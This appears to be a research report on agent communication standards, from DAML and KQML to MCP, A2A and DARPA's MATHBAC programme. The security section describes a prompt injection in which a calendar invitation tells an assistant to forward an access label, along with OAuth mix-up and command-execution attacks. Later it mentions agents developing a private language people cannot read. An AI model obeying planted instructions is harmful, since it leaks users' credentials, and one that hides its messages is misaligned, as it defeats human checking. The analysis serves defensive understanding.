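DARPA handled standardization better with DAML than with KQML. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and director of its standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), helped develop DAML, as did W3C staff. Hendler (2000) also thanked Ora Lassila for persuading the group to build on RDF, W3C's existing format for simple statements about things on the web.

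European researchers had a similar language called OIL, which the European Union supported. Its designers had based it on description logics, a family of formal languages whose properties mathematicians had studied closely. The more an author can express in such a language, the more work a program generally needs to draw every valid conclusion. One of the Knowledge Sharing Effort's working groups had already struggled with this trade-off in the early 1990s.

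The Americans and Europeans merged their work. The October 2000 release of DAML's first ontology language already listed Ian Horrocks and Frank van Harmelen, two of OIL's designers, among its main contributors. By November there was a joint committee, which Hendler described in *Joint EU/US ad hoc Agent Markup Language Committee* as having no official relationship with the US government, the EU programme or W3C. It had about a dozen members and advisers, who had no rival products to protect. The combined language, DAML+OIL, became the starting point for a W3C working group. In February 2004 W3C published the result as a standard, the Web Ontology Language (OWL). It came in three versions, which let ontology authors choose between expressive power and easier reasoning.

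DAML started in July 2000 and was to end in 2003, but DARPA extended it to 2005, and by May 2003 it had 23 research teams, according to DARPA (2003). BBN was in charge of transition, as it was for S-BGP. In June 2002, DARPA's *DAML Program* (2002) reported that OWL was "already viewed as transition success" and that the emphasis was moving to military applications. W3C finished OWL twenty months later. DARPA evidently counted adoption by a standards body as success, before anyone could know how widely websites would use the standard.

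### A standard without the web of agents

DAML led to a W3C standard, OWL, less than four years after the programme began, whereas BGPsec took about two decades. W3C issued a second version of OWL in 2009, after DARPA's funding had ended, so other people were maintaining the language by then. Some of the Knowledge Sharing Effort's ideas also lasted. Thomas Gruber, a co-author of the 1991 paper, later wrote that the layers Neches and colleagues had described "survived somewhat scathed" in the Semantic Web, W3C's plan to make web content usable by machines.

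OWL also had serious users, especially in biology and medicine. The Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do, is available in OWL, and SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for medical records, uses OWL for its logical definitions. Software can check vocabularies of this size for contradictions and work out which terms belong under which others. In each case an organisation maintains the vocabulary, and the hospitals or laboratories that use it already need to agree on terms. A harbour and a shipping agent that meet for the first time on the web have no such organisation and no existing need to agree on terms.

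The general web of agents never became part of ordinary life, although a project called Agentcities set out in 2001 to build a worldwide, open network of services run by agents (UMBC AgentWeb, *Organizations*, 2005). Site owners had little reason to write OWL while few agents could read it, and developers had little reason to build such agents while few pages were marked up. DNSSEC had the same problem, since few resolvers checked its signatures.

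A simpler kind of markup did spread later. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things such as recipes, events and products. A site that used it could get a more detailed entry in search results, so even the first site to adopt it could benefit immediately. Most of this markup needs none of OWL's advanced reasoning, and mainly a few search engines used it, rather than many independent agents.

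### Funding or the state of AI

DARPA's funding of KQML covered research, a specification and working code, but not adoption outside its own programmes. With TCP/IP, DARPA had also paid for a network with many users, and the Pentagon had then made the protocol compulsory on that network. DAML had more teams than KQML and closer ties to a standards body, but nobody paid ordinary site owners to mark up their pages. The Pentagon could perhaps have created some demand by requiring its suppliers to publish their catalogues in DAML. That might have produced useful agents for military supply, but restaurants and dentists would probably have had little reason to adopt the language.

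FIPA's experience also counts against funding as the main explanation. It had private rather than public sponsorship, and its members were large companies with customers and their own reasons to want a standard, yet its language did no better than KQML at connecting strangers' agents. The comparison is imperfect because FIPA copied much of KQML's design and may have inherited its faults.

The state of AI seems the larger cause. Neches and colleagues wrote in 1991 that they were "not yet technically ready" to realise their vision, partly because nobody agreed on what shared ontologies should contain. KQML's designers then borrowed a method that had worked for the internet, where IP carries data without regard to its meaning. That is enough for email, which a person reads, and for file transfer, where the receiving program only has to store the file. But a KQML agent had to understand the content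 and act on it, and programs in the 1990s could do this only with terms that somebody had already defined for them. There was also little demand. Labrou and Finin later recalled that when KQML first appeared, "there were no agents".

Language models remove much of this obstacle. A current model can read the harbour's ordinary web page, recognise that a tanker is a ship and convert feet to metres without any markup, so the site owner no longer has to write everything twice. Designers of agent protocols can also rely on plain language for much of what they need to convey, as in MCP, where the model receives a written description of each tool. An argument for DARPA funding based on the need for shared vocabularies would be much weaker now than in 2000.

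Models can still misread an ambiguous message. If a page says only "depth 40", a model has to guess the unit, and two models may guess differently without detecting the mismatch. This hardly matters for a restaurant booking, but a ship's draught or a drug dose needs an agreed definition. OWL's users in medicine pay to maintain such definitions.

The other criticisms from the 1990s apply to language models almost unchanged. An outsider can't verify what a company's model believes any better than what a FIPA agent believed, and a fluent message can be as false as one in KQML. Two agents may understand "$5 a unit until Friday" the same way and still lack a common rule on whether it binds the seller, or proof that the seller's agent had the authority to make the offer.

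## MCP, A2A and the private setting of AI agent standards

Companies wrote the main protocols for agents based on language models. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google followed with Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. A2A connects one agent to another that somebody else runs. One foundation, funded largely by technology companies, has hosted both protocols since August 2026.

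MCP saves work the way KIF was supposed to in the 1990s, because each application and each tool needs one connector instead of one for every pairing.

### Reading a calendar through MCP

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications. It can run on the user's computer or on a company's machines. It supplies a name, a plain-language description and a list of the necessary inputs for each tool. The application passes these to its language model, which decides when to use the tool and what inputs to give it.

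Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant to book a dental check-up for an afternoon next week when she is free. The assistant has never used her calendar before.

1. The assistant contacts the calendar company's MCP server. The server refuses the request and gives the address of the service that grants access.
2. That service opens a page in Maria's browser. She signs in and agrees that the assistant may read her calendar but not change it.
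3. The service gives the assistant a token, a string of characters that works as a limited, temporary key. The assistant never sees Maria's password.
4. The assistant asks the server for its list of tools. One is "list_events", with a description and two inputs, a first and a last date.
5. The model chooses this tool and fills in the dates, and the application sends the request:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (the token)
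MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_events

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "list_events",
   "arguments": {"from": "2026-12-14", "to": "2026-12-18"},
   "_meta": {(protocol version, client's name and abilities)}}}
```

6. The server checks the token and returns the week's events as text. The model works out that Maria is free on Tuesday from 14:00.

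The steps for granting access come from OAuth, an IETF standard that many websites use to let one service use a person's account on another. The application attaches the token, so the model never has to handle it.

The "_meta" field is new. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, compares messages before and after the July 2026 version. Previously, the client and server opened with a handshake to agree on a version and describe their abilities, and the server could then start a session. A company running a server on many machines had to send each request to one that recognised the session. Now every request carries the information the server needs, so any machine can answer it. A client can still request a server's abilities in advance.

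### Handing the booking over through A2A

The dentist's practice uses a booking agent from another company. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a programmer's guide on the foundation's website, explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. Maria's assistant can't see which model the booking agent uses, what tools it has or how it plans its work. It sees only an agent card, which the booking agent's operator publishes at a fixed path on the practice's web domain. A shortened card might read:

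```
{"name": "Dental booking agent",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "https://dentist.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "book",
    "name": "Book an appointment",
    "description": "Finds and reserves a time with a dentist"}]}
```

1. The assistant reads the card, finds a suitable skill and picks the first connection method on the list that it supports.
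2. It sends a message in plain words asking for a check-up for Maria on Tuesday 15 December, after 14:00.
3. The booking agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and sets its state to "working". It looks in the practice's diary, perhaps through an MCP server of its own.
4. Two times are free, so the agent changes the state to "input required" and asks which one Maria would like. The assistant picks 16:00 and includes the task's identifier in its reply.
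5. The agent changes the state to "completed" and returns an artifact, A2A's term for what a task produces. Here it is a confirmation with the time and address.

The assistant can't add the appointment to Maria's calendar because she gave it read-only access. It has to ask her for wider access first.

A booking takes seconds, so the assistant can wait for the reply. For a task that lasts an hour, it can check back at intervals, hold a connection open for updates or give the other agent a web address for notifications.

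A2A's rules cover behaviour that both sides can observe. For example, if the assistant sends another message to a completed task, the booking agent must return a particular error, and anyone with a log of the exchange can check whether it did. FIPA's rules about what an agent believed could not be checked this way.

The practice could also have offered an MCP tool called "book_appointment". That would suit a caller who knows exactly what to enter, whereas A2A suits work that takes time or needs discussion. The difference has narrowed because the July 2026 version of MCP lets a server reply that it needs more input before it can finish, and an optional extension, which Amazon contributed, handles long tasks. Developers may increasingly have to choose between two protocols that can do the same job.

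### What the booking leaves unsettled

Maria's assistant had to already know the dentist's web address. An A2A client can consult a registry of agents, but there is no universal registry like the one for domain names. KQML's designers also did not specify how an agent would find a facilitator.

A2A also handles permission less completely than the calendar example does. The agent card lists the kind of credential the booking agent accepts, but under Google's 2025 A2A specification, the client must obtain it outside the protocol. The practice's software company and the assistant's company may therefore need to arrange access beforehand. Even a valid credential only identifies the caller, so if the practice charges €50 for a missed appointment, the messages don't prove that Maria agreed to pay it.

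Several companies have written payment protocols to supply such proof. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a digital record of what an agent may buy, and the merchant and the payment company can check that record. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google and PayPal use A2A to connect the shopping agent with the merchant's agent, and AP2 to authorise the payment. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has another, x402, for automatically paying websites that require payment. A shop that wants to sell to every agent may need to support more than one protocol.

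Most designs for agent identity start from domain names. The first stable version of A2A added signed agent cards, so a client can check that a card comes from the owner of the domain and that nobody has altered it. The Agent Name Service, proposed in May 2025, would add a directory modelled on DNS, with a certificate for each agent's name. These schemes depend on the security of DNS, and few owners of .com names sign their DNS records. Web certificates fill much of that gap, but certificate companies issue them to anyone who can show control of the domain, so a fraudster who registers a convincing name can also publish a correctly signed card.

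### From company projects to a foundation

Anthropic ran MCP without formal rules at first. In July 2025 the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), introduced a process for anyone to propose changes. That December Anthropic handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects for the industry. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its launch with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block.

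Anthropic's employees kept control of MCP after the handover. Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposals. The group includes two lead maintainers, who can veto any of its decisions and appoint and remove its other members. Both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Soria Parra co-invented MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April, four months after the handover.

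The six other core maintainers include engineers from Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They hold their places as individuals, without term limits, and would keep them if they changed employer. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal body must approve them. The open licence on the specification and code also gives other companies some protection, because a dissatisfied company could copy them and develop its own version. Few users would switch to that version unless other large companies left too.

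Google gave up more formal control of A2A. Linux Foundation (2025) announced on 23 June 2025, about two months after A2A's publication, that it would host the project. A March 2026 copy of the project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives eight companies one seat and one vote each on the technical committee: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. If only the minimum of four members attend a meeting, three votes can settle a question. The committee was to choose a permanent arrangement to take effect after eighteen months, which means December 2026 unless it picked another date.

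A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. According to Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation*, the foundation's Governing Board controls strategy and the budget, while its Technical Committee decides which projects to admit. Companies pay for influence over both. The foundation's price list puts Platinum membership at $350,000, which includes a guaranteed board seat, and all eight Platinum places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect people to shared seats. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their number of employees. All members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs extra.

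Universities, non-profits and government bodies can join for free as associates, without a vote or a board seat. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists national laboratories and government agencies among the members.

Nalley (2026), who works for Amazon and chairs the board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board gave each Platinum member one representative on the Technical Committee. However, Platinum membership does not include a vote on the text of MCP. The foundation's promise of "governance that no single participant controls" therefore describes A2A reasonably well, but not MCP, where two employees of one company can block any change.

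Control by a few people has helped MCP avoid some of OSI's troubles. OSI's committees kept rival designs as options, whereas agent companies have sometimes merged theirs. IBM folded its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, direct competitors, agreed on one way for a tool to show a chart or form inside a conversation, and launched it as MCP Apps in January 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support it. Nalley credits the foundation's neutrality for the agreement, although the agreement came less than seven weeks after the foundation's launch and built on earlier work by OpenAI and outside developers.

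### How many people use them

Nearly all the adoption figures come from organisations that want the protocols to succeed. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the July version, counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code for building clients and servers. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. For A2A, the Linux Foundation reported more than 150 supporting organisations after one year. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) gives the foundation's count of its members.

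| Measure | Figure | Date | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads of MCP's main SDKs | Close to 500 million | July 2026 | Model Context Protocol |
| The same | Over 400 million | July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Organisations supporting A2A | Over 150 | August 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Members of the foundation | Over 250 | August 2026 | The foundation, through Axios |

Downloads are a poor measure of users because a software company's test system may download the same SDK every time it rebuilds a program, which can happen hundreds of times a day. A fourfold rise still suggests real growth, unless testing habits changed a great deal in the same months. The count of A2A's supporters may also overstate use, because a company can announce support without using the protocol. Twenty computer makers made similar announcements in 1985, when they promised products for OSI's TP-4.

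Specific uses are more convincing. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says in MCP's announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. The foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way. Reports of security faults are also evidence of use, and they come from people with less reason to promote the protocols.

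### Faults and repairs

The first version of MCP had no common scheme for controlling access to remote servers. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) points out that the project has added one in stages and that older servers may not have kept up.

| Version | Main change to access control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No common scheme for remote servers |
| March 2025 | Access through OAuth |
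| June 2025 | Clients request a token for one named server, so that another server can't reuse it |
| November 2025 | A client can identify itself through a document on its own web domain |
| July 2026 | A client must check which service issued a reply before acting on it |

The last change prevents what security engineers call a mix-up attack. Suppose Maria's assistant uses two access services, one legitimate and one run by a criminal. The criminal's service can cause the assistant to misidentify which service sent a reply. The assistant then sends the criminal a code that the legitimate service issued, and the criminal can exchange it for access to Maria's calendar. Under the new rule, the legitimate service includes its name in the reply, and the assistant uses the code only with that service.

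The November 2025 change addresses a problem that MCP introduced. With ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with each service in advance, so the service can check it. MCP is meant to connect clients and servers that have never dealt with each other, so it originally let clients register themselves automatically. But a malicious client could register under a trusted name and trick people into granting access. The newer method identifies a client by a web address that its developer controls. The project now advises against automatic registration but still supports it for older software, so the fix will spread only as developers update.

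A more disputed fault concerns servers on the user's own computer. To start such a server, the application runs whatever command is in its settings. An attacker who can change the settings, for instance through a web form for adding servers, can run any program on that machine. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in the spring of 2026, reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live services this way. OX sells a product that detects the problem. The numbers in the paper's title measure how widely the code has spread, not how many people were attacked.

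According to Tom's Hardware, OX repeatedly asked Anthropic for a change that would protect everyone at once, such as a list of permitted commands in the SDKs. Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was intended and that developers were responsible for checking what went into the settings. Some affected products, including LiteLLM, then issued their own fixes, but others had not when OX published. Anthropic has a point, because a program for starting other programs has to run commands. But its refusal left each developer to find the danger separately. OX sought the remedy from Anthropic even though the company had handed MCP to the foundation months earlier.

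Another flaw had to be fixed server by server. Some MCP tools fetch web pages for the user, and an attacker can give such a tool an address in the server owner's private network that the server can reach but the attacker can't. In October 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, five organisations had fixed this flaw in their servers: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital agency and an Indonesian city. To prevent a similar attack, A2A's specification recommends that agents not send notifications to private network addresses, but it doesn't forbid this.

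The July 2026 version removed some risks and added others. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an assessment by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that belongs to the foundation. Akamai welcomed the end of sessions and of unprompted requests from servers, but warned that the new header lines, which repeat the tool's name outside the main message, might not match the message. A company's security filter could read "list_events" in the header and let the request through, while the message calls a tool that deletes events. The server can prevent this attack by checking that the tool names in the header and the message match.

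Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version of MCP moves enforcement from the protocol to developers. Without sessions, a server that needs to keep information between requests gives the model a label to include in later ones. The MCP project prefers this design partly because the model can see the label. But if a careless developer accepts the label as proof of access, it becomes a password in the model's text.

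Someone could steal the label with a planted instruction, such as a note in a calendar invitation telling Maria's assistant to forward the label to a certain address. The MCP server would correctly deliver the note with the week's events, and the model might follow it. Neither MCP nor A2A can prevent this, because language models take in data and instructions as the same kind of text. The application can reduce the damage by getting Maria's approval before it sends anything to a stranger.

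### The IETF and W3C

MCP's access rules rely heavily on standards that the IETF had finished before MCP existed. The method of tying a token to one server dates from 2020, and the protection against mix-up attacks dates from 2022. MCP's developers took several versions to include both. A2A similarly relies on the web's existing protocols and certificates.

In 2025 the IETF's OAuth working group also adopted a draft that describes how a client can identify itself using its own domain, the method MCP now prefers. Adoption gives the working group control of the text but doesn't mean the group has agreed on it. The same year the IETF set up the Web Bot Auth group, which is working on signatures that automated programs, including agents, can use to identify themselves to websites.

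Most IETF documents about agents are individual drafts, which anyone may post and no working group has adopted. Many of them concern how agents should find, name and talk to one another. The Agent Name Service started as one of these drafts, and the IETF did not endorse it by publishing it.

W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group started in 2025. Another W3C community group is developing WebMCP, a proposal from Google and Microsoft engineers that would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Anyone can join a community group, and these groups can publish reports, but only a formal working group can turn a document into a W3C standard.

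MCP and A2A are not IETF or W3C standards. The foundation's director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that there is "a big difference between an open protocol and open standard", by which he meant that companies want all the connected layers to be open and to work together. In an older sense, a standard is open when the people who have to follow it can take part in deciding what it contains. Anyone can read the MCP and A2A specifications, propose changes and follow the discussions without paying, but most users have no vote on the contents. Participation in the IETF is also free, and its chairs have to find rough consensus among participants before a proposal can proceed.

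### Speed and its costs

MCP went through five versions in about 610 days, while an IETF standard in Simcoe's sample took 774 days on average. A2A reached its first stable version in eleven months. This comparison makes the newer protocols look somewhat better than they are, because an IETF standard is meant to stay unchanged once finished. MCP's developers withdrew its opening handshake after twenty months, and Ghumare says nearly every 2025 guide to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its details.

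The pace did let developers correct mistakes while there were fewer systems to change. Large companies had complained that sessions made MCP hard to run on many machines, and the July version addressed this. Amazon, Cloudflare and others supported the new version as soon as it came out, faster than anyone could have replaced BGP.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project is now deliberately slowing the pace of changes to its standard. Withdrawn features must keep working for at least a year. In November 2026 the project announced on its blog a fixed schedule of two versions a year, starting on 30 March 2027, with planning to begin eight months before each release. In the final month, the core maintainers will accept only urgent repairs, and only after a full vote.

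The protocols fall short of their stated aims mainly when the parties have no existing relationship. The A2A project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that agents can discover each other's abilities, manage shared tasks and exchange information securely without revealing how they work internally. Two companies with a contract can already do all of this, but Maria's assistant can do it with the dentist only if it knows where to look, can get a credential and doesn't need to prove what she authorised. The foundation set up working groups on identity and trust and on commerce in early 2026, so its members evidently don't consider these matters settled.

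Small organisations may also struggle to keep up with the pace of change. A mail program that follows the 1982 rules can still exchange simple messages with a modern server, but a dentist who installs a booking agent in 2026 can't expect it to work for even five years without updates. The dentist will probably have to pay a software company to maintain it.

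## MATHBAC: DARPA's 2026 programme on how AI agents communicate

On 7 April, a few weeks after A2A reached its first stable version, DARPA offered to fund mathematics that would explain how agents ought to communicate. The programme announcement, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), concerns teams of agents that do scientific research together. In chemistry, for example, one agent might propose a new molecule, a second simulate it and a third look for mistakes.

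### What DARPA thinks is missing

DARPA mentions MCP and A2A as protocols that define the form and order of agents' messages. It criticises developers for putting teams of agents together by trial and error. For example, a developer decides a job needs four agents, gives each a role, chooses which reports to which, then adjusts whatever seems to go wrong. DARPA calls this "Edisonian", after Thomas Edison's habit of testing one material after another. The method can produce good results, but the developer can't explain why an arrangement worked or predict whether it would suit another problem.

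"Protocol" therefore has a wider meaning in MATHBAC than in MCP and A2A. It covers how many agents a team has, what kind they are, and which agents communicate with each other at each stage. MCP and A2A leave those choices to the developer.

DARPA also distinguishes three levels of communication, citing a 1949 book by Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver. The lowest concerns whether symbols arrive accurately, the next whether the receiver understands what the sender meant, and the highest whether the message has the intended effect. TCP/IP works at the lowest level. If the harbour database in the KQML example sends "40" and the shipping planner receives "40", TCP has worked correctly, even if the planner mistakes feet for metres. MATHBAC is mainly about the two higher levels, where DARPA says coordination is currently "all hand-curated".

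That is an exaggeration. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a paper on AI in manufacturing, describes two systems that already automate part of the job. DyLAN, from 2023, changes which agents communicate while they work, based on a score of each agent's importance. In LMAC, from 2026, a language model designs the protocol and keeps refining it. Both tune an arrangement against a score, but a good score does not explain why the arrangement works or when it will stop working, which is what DARPA wants to know.

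### An agent as an operator

The first of MATHBAC's two technical areas is the mathematics of these protocols. DARPA suggests treating an agent as an operator, the mathematical term for anything that turns an input into an output. The input might be a question and some measurements, and the output an answer. In between, the agent has an internal state, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers call the space of such numbers the model's latent space.

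Engineers can often predict how a heating system will behave without knowing how it works inside. They try many settings, record the room temperature and fit a simple model to the results, a method called system identification. MATHBAC's teams must do the same for agents, and by month nine they should have simplified models that predict an agent's output to a specified accuracy. Designers could use these models to compare many arrangements of agents without paying to run the agents themselves.

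The methods must work for agents with an open latent space, agents with a closed one, and groups that mix the two. Anyone can inspect the internal numbers of a model with downloadable weights, but companies rarely let outsiders see those of their best commercial models. In its June answers to applicants' questions, DARPA (2026) said teams could use a commercial model's latent space if they can show they have access, for example with a letter from the company.

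DARPA hopes to borrow from the mathematics of large calculations, and one of its examples is preconditioning. Many physics problems reduce to a huge set of equations, which a computer solves by repeatedly improving a guess. If each round leaves 90% of the error, reducing the error to 1% takes 44 rounds. A preconditioner is a quick, approximate solver that helps in every round. If it cuts the error left by each round to 50%, seven rounds are enough, so it is worth using unless it makes each round take more than about six times as long. For many such problems, mathematicians can estimate the benefit beforehand from the spectrum, a set of numbers that characterises the equations and preconditioner combined. The equivalent for agents would be to calculate in advance whether a small, fast model's drafts will help a larger model reach the answer sooner.

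The theory of preconditioning is strongest for linear equations, in which doubling the input doubles the output. Language models are not linear, and changing one word can reverse an answer. The same question can also get different answers on two runs. DARPA therefore asks for models that describe an agent only "locally", meaning for inputs of a similar kind. But in a long project each agent's output becomes another's input, so a small error in the first simplified model can give the next model an input outside the range where it is accurate. This seems to be the largest technical risk in the first area.

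### Three agents and two ways to talk

Suppose three agents have to identify an unknown molecule from its spectrum, here meaning a pattern of peaks that a laboratory instrument records. The proposer suggests a structure. The simulator works out what peaks that structure would produce, and the critic compares them with the measured ones. The agents go round four times and write twelve messages of 500 tokens each. (Tokens in this sense are the words and parts of words that a language model processes, not access keys like the one in the calendar example.)

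With a shared transcript, each agent rereads everything before it writes. With a relay, each agent reads only the latest message. The agents write 6,000 tokens either way, but they read very different amounts:

- Shared transcript: 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 messages, or 33,000 tokens
- Relay: 11 messages, or 5,500 tokens

The transcript uses 39,000 tokens in total and the relay uses 11,500. The relay's proposer can't see its earlier suggestions, so it may repeat them. Suppose the transcript finds the right structure for 80% of molecules and the relay for 50%, and a quick laboratory test shows whether an answer is right. The designer wants a success rate of at least 80%.

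| Arrangement | Success rate | Average tokens | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared transcript | 80% | 39,000 | 12 |
| Relay, one try | 50% | 11,500 | 12 |
| Relay, up to three tries, if failures are bad luck | 87.5% | 20,125 | 21 |
| Relay, up to three tries, if the same molecules always fail | 50% | 23,000 | 24 |
| Relay, then the transcript if it fails | At least 80% | 31,000 | 18 |

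If the relay fails through bad luck, three tries work better than the transcript and use about half the tokens. If it fails because some molecules can't be solved without a memory of earlier attempts, more tries don't help, and switching to the transcript after the first failure is better. If time matters more than tokens, the transcript is best from the start because it needs the fewest messages.

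The designer must choose the arrangement with the lowest weighted sum of tokens and time among those that reach the required success rate. Trial and error can solve this for three agents and one type of molecule, but the number of possibilities grows very fast. Three agents have six one-way channels, each open or closed, so there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns for a single round. If the pattern can change in each of four rounds, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million. Ten agents have 90 channels and more than 10²⁷ patterns for one round. With a theory of why the relay fails, the designer could rule out most of these without a trial.

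DARPA also wants an "oracle", a way to confirm that the receiver understood a message. For the harbour database, the oracle might ask the planner whether a ship that needs 13 metres of water can use a pier 40 feet deep. Forty feet is about 12.2 metres, so a planner that answers yes has received the number without understanding what it means.

Each team in this area must deliver a mathematical framework to DARPA by month 12, software for designing protocols by month 14, and a catalogue of design principles and the best protocols for particular tasks by month 16.

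### General principles from data

The second technical area covers what agents should communicate to one another. DARPA wants agents to reduce large amounts of data to short, general principles that the whole team can share. Its example is a set of experiments on reactions between acids and bases. A model turns the data from each experiment into points in its latent space. Some features of those points appear in every experiment, and others appear in only one. The common features should correspond to what makes a reaction an acid-base reaction. Teams must build a tool to find such features, a "Principle Speaker" to put them into words and an "Orchestrator" to decide how the agents should learn them.

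The first of two tests requires the agents to rediscover a known law from data, after training only on literature older than the discovery. One suggested target is the Karplus equation, which relates the shape of a molecule to a detail of its spectrum. Ordinary language models are trained on textbooks that contain this equation, so a team has to prove that its agents are not reproducing it from their training data. In the second test, the agents must find something new. The announcement schedules this for months five to seven, which is very fast for discovering a law of nature, but a "surprising correlation", which is easier to find, would also count.

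### Phases, money and tests

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 18 months |
| Scope of each project | One technical area | Both areas together |
| Agents | Fixed | Able to change themselves |
| Funding | At most $2 million per award | Not yet announced |
| Main comparison | The best current system of agents for scientific discovery | Human experts with hand-made protocols and current models |

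A "fixed" agent does not change during or after a task. A team may train its agents beforehand or swap one for another between tasks. In the second phase, agents may rewrite their own code, retrain, split into specialists or create new agents. DARPA wants teams to learn how to improve communication among fixed agents first, so that they can then let the agents evolve slowly.

The agents might also develop their own language. DARPA says such work may lead towards "Neuralese", the machine language in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast about AI. A private language could save many tokens, but people would find it harder to check what the agents were telling one another. The provisional goals for the second phase concern how well the agents solve new problems, and none requires that people be able to read the agents' messages.

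A separate team from a government body or a government-sponsored research centre will run the tests. By month four, it will give the other teams its scoring rules. For the first technical area, these must cover at least improvement in success rate, gain in speed and how well a method carries over to related tasks. The announcement sets no numerical targets. From month eight, the testers will compare each team with the newest version of the best available system, which DARPA calls a "living metric". A method that works as promised may therefore still fall behind if commercial systems improve quickly.

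DARPA has partly allowed for this by requiring teams to explain their successes and failures mathematically, as well as report scores. The testers must also validate the method themselves. In its answers to applicants, DARPA rules out proposals that show only better performance. A company would be less likely to set such a condition, because it can sell a faster system without knowing why it is faster.

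The $2 million limit is fairly normal for this kind of work. A full MATHBAC award comes to $1.5 million a year. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026) reports a three-year award from another DARPA programme, or about $1.7 million a year. DARPA expects to make several MATHBAC awards but has not published a total budget.

DARPA's *Proposers Day* (2026) advertised a briefing for applicants on 21 April, and proposals were due on 16 June. The announcement gave 15 September as the estimated start date. DARPA does not seem to have named any winners by early December.

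### What the programme does not fund

MATHBAC has no research task on how agents prove their identity, show what their users have authorised, find one another or make payments. These are the gaps that MCP and A2A left in Maria's dental booking. Security comes up only in the rules for research teams, whose senior staff DARPA checks for foreign influence. A team could perhaps choose cybersecurity as its scientific field, but DARPA says only applying existing AI tools to it would not qualify. The programme also excludes research on human subjects, so it can't study whether people understand what their agents have agreed to.

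DARPA does not require the teams to work with a standards body, whereas W3C staff helped design DAML. In the April version of the answers, DARPA (2026) described MATHBAC as early research "where commercialization is not anticipated". The June version omits those words, but the omission may mean very little, because they were part of an explanation of why applicants did not have to share the costs.

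DARPA expects most MATHBAC work to count as fundamental research, which teams may publish freely, though it can still select a proposal that needs restrictions. For software, it encourages teams to grant at least "government purpose rights", which let federal agencies use the code and share it for government work. These rights are much narrower than those of an open-source licence, and the announcement does not require teams to release their design software to the public, whereas Berkeley Unix came with its source code.

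### How far the comparison with TCP/IP holds

DARPA itself compares MATHBAC to TCP/IP, whose development it recalls guiding fifty years ago. It describes the programme's first aims as an "already ambitious semantic extension of TCP/IP". The programme's web page, DARPA's *MATHBAC* (2026), promises "common protocols" for agents. The funding methods are also somewhat similar. DARPA paid several teams to turn the theory behind TCP/IP into working software before anyone had a product to sell from it, and it will fund MATHBAC in the same way.

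But the problems are quite different. TCP/IP connected networks that belonged to different organisations, whereas a MATHBAC team chooses all its agents and can decide which of them communicate. Nobody has that control over Maria's assistant and the dentist's booking agent, which come from different companies.

The restriction to science also removes conflicts of interest between agents. DARPA chose scientific problems because they come with a large, organised body of knowledge and a clear way to check the answers. "Success rate" has an obvious meaning when all the agents in a chemistry team are working towards one answer, but not when one agent is buying and another is selling. The pattern of messages that closes a deal fastest may also get the buyer the worst price. Smith and Cohen's definitions for agent languages had the same limitation in the 1990s.

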